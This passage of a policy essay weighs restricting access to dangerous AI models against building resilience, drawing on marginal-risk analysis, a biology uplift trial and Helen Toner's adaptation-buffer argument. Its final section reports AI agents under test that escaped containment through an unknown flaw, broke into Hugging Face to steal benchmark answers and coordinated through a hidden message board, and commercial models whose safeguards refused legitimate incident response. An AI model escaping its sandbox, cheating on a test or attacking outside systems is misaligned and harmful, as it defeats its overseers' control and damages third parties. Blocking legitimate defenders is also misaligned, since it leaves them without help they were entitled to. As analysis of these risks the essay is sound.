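| After the first layer | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| After the second layer | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| After the third layer | 1 | 43 | 44 |

The first layer still stops 80% of the attackers. But most of those who get past it are professionals, so the later layers stop a smaller share, and 44 attacks succeed instead of 8. A company that tested each layer separately against all 1,000 attackers would find that each stopped 80%, and might wrongly conclude that only 0.8% would get past all three.

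Layers can also share a weakness. If a hospital is an approved user of Mythos, a thief with one employee's login might reach both the model and the hospital's network. If the developer's classifier and the hospital's alarm system rely on the same AI model, one trick might fool both. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) compares dependence on one model to the Meltdown and Spectre attacks, which threatened many systems at once because many computers used similar chips. The paper suggests that open models may reduce this danger because people can customise them more, which may make their behaviour more varied.

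### Why biology differs from cybersecurity

A software maintainer can repair a flaw once and send the repair to every user, but developing a vaccine, testing it and giving it to millions of people takes months at best. Defenders therefore need much more time to prepare for a new virus than for a new software exploit.

Biological attacks are also harder to carry out than cyberattacks. One skilled person can write an exploit and share the file with thousands of others. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attacker must obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and have practical skills that are hard to learn from written instructions.

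Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners with those practical skills. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had their safety classifiers turned off, so the trial gives some idea of what a beginner could do with a copied model.

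Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without it. The tasks were harder for both groups than they expected, and AI helped much less.

The trial doesn't show that AI is useless to beginners. So few people finished that the researchers had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handwork is easier to learn by watching.

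The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. On the other hand, a trained biologist might get more out of the same models, because she would notice their mistakes. A bigger limitation is that the trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

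ARI, which campaigns for stricter rules, claims in its briefing that about 100,000 people worldwide could already engineer a pandemic virus. If that is roughly right, a gate on AI does little to stop those people, who don't need a model to teach them. Controls on DNA and other materials apply to them as well as to beginners.

### Compared with what?

A gate is useful only if the model behind it would let people do more harm than they can do already. Kapoor and colleagues call this difference "marginal risk". They developed their test for open-weight models, but a gatekeeper could use it too. It has six steps:

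1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An analyst can make the comparison with web search, older software or a closed model. A closed model isn't automatically safe, so the analyst also has to ask how well its safeguards work. Kapoor and his colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete.

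They then assessed two cases themselves. For programs that find software flaws automatically, they judged the marginal risk of open models low, because attackers had used similar tools for years and defenders could use them too. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged the marginal risk considerable. Open models let people with little skill produce such images of a particular person, and some of these models can run on a phone.

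They made their judgement about software flaws in February 2024, assuming that defenders would continue to have better tools and that AI progress would not change the balance dramatically. Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits is a good reason to repeat the analysis. Publishing its weights in April 2026 would probably have added a lot to what criminals could do, but publishing them would add much less once criminals can download an equally skilled model.

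The choice of comparison can also hide a growing danger. Suppose a beginner has a 1% chance of carrying out some attack, and each year's new open model adds one percentage point. If developers compare each model only with the previous year's, every release looks almost harmless, but after ten years the chance is 11%. Developers could catch this increase by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as having no AI.

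A comparison on release day can also become outdated, because users may later train away a model's safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends deciding in advance what would trigger a new evaluation. This is sensible, but developers can't withdraw the weights after release.

Marginal risk doesn't settle whether a company should release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't weigh the added danger against the benefits of release, and that it can't cover risks nobody has thought of.

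### How much should society rely on restricting access?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prioritize resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They consider restriction brittle because one leaked model or a cheaper training method could defeat it everywhere at once. They also argue that restriction keeps useful tools from defenders and concentrates power in a few companies.

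Their later essay gives a precedent from cybersecurity. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have been far better than people at finding some kinds of flaw. Defenders came to rely on the same tools, and had better access than attackers to the systems they were testing. The comparison with Mythos is imperfect because a person usually had to turn the flaws those tools found into a working attack, while Mythos can do that itself.

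People who favour restriction can reply that resilience takes years to build and attackers won't wait. The essay concedes much of this, accepting that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended and that restricting access may help in the short run. It also says governments find restriction tempting because an official can give orders to a few companies, whereas resilience requires money, new laws and cooperation among many organisations.

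Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument is that restriction delays wider access by only months, so governments have to do the slower work of building other protections anyway. To make the restriction last, a government would also have to control open-weight models, and perhaps eventually what researchers could publish.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the months before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and wants to use them to prepare. Officials could help power and water companies improve their security and plan how to recover from large attacks. They could also prepare for biological attacks by expanding DNA screening and disease monitoring, stockpiling protective equipment and investing in vaccines that work against many viruses.

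Toner supports delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities for a limited time. She also wants better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do, so that defenders can start earlier. But she thinks a permanent restriction would fail because matching a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors could watch a few large facilities at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

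Others think some harms are so severe that dangerous models should never become widely available. Toner credits Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang with an unusually clear version of this view. They would track advanced chips, lock down the weights of dangerous models and add technical safeguards against misuse. The earlier layer example helps to explain their concern. If ten groups each attempt a biological attack, and each has a 0.8% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

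1 − 0.992¹⁰ ≈ 8%

If someone copies the model and only one layer of protection remains, and each group's chance of success rises to 20%, the chance that at least one of ten groups succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A country could tolerate an 8% chance that one more hospital has to restore its files, but not an 8% chance of a pandemic that kills millions. It also might not get another opportunity to adapt.

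The severity of a harm is a good reason to want a lasting restriction, but it doesn't make one easier to enforce. Toner accepts that a single attack could be catastrophic and that the buffer may turn out to be too short, but she objects that a lasting ban would be both invasive and ineffective. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* likewise argues that controls modelled on nuclear nonproliferation are no longer enough, because people can run capable models on their own hardware.

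The two sides may be closer than they sound. Toner finds that many advocates of restriction, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two, which is not far from her own position. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a complement to limiting what models can do.

Combining restrictions with spending on defenses seems right, but the balance should differ between fields. In cybersecurity, defenders need the same skills as attackers, so a long restriction does a lot of harm, and paying to fix vulnerabilities is probably more useful. In biology, few people have a good reason to ask for help making a dangerous virus, and vaccines and stockpiles take years to prepare, so a longer restriction is easier to justify, as long as the gatekeeper admits the researchers who develop those vaccines.

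### The developer's own systems

A customer gate doesn't control what a model does inside the company that built it, where staff may turn safeguards off for testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. To measure the models' full ability, it had reduced their refusals and left out the classifiers that protect its public service.

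The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models escaped through an unknown flaw they found in a program that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI (2026), they guessed that Hugging Face might have the test answers and broke into its systems to get them. About 700 AI agents attacked the company over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which cites METR's investigation.

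No customer was involved, so stricter vetting would have made no difference. OpenAI needed better containment and a faster response to warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had alerted staff to suspicious activity, and they traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided not to stop the test. OpenAI has since tightened its infrastructure controls and says this slows its research.

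Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. When its team tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but its account is a plausible example of the wrongful blocks that other security workers have described.

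Hugging Face then fixed the underlying flaws and reported the attack to law enforcement, according to ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent*. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the attack. Other defenders would benefit from keeping a model they can run themselves, in case a commercial one refuses to help in an emergency.
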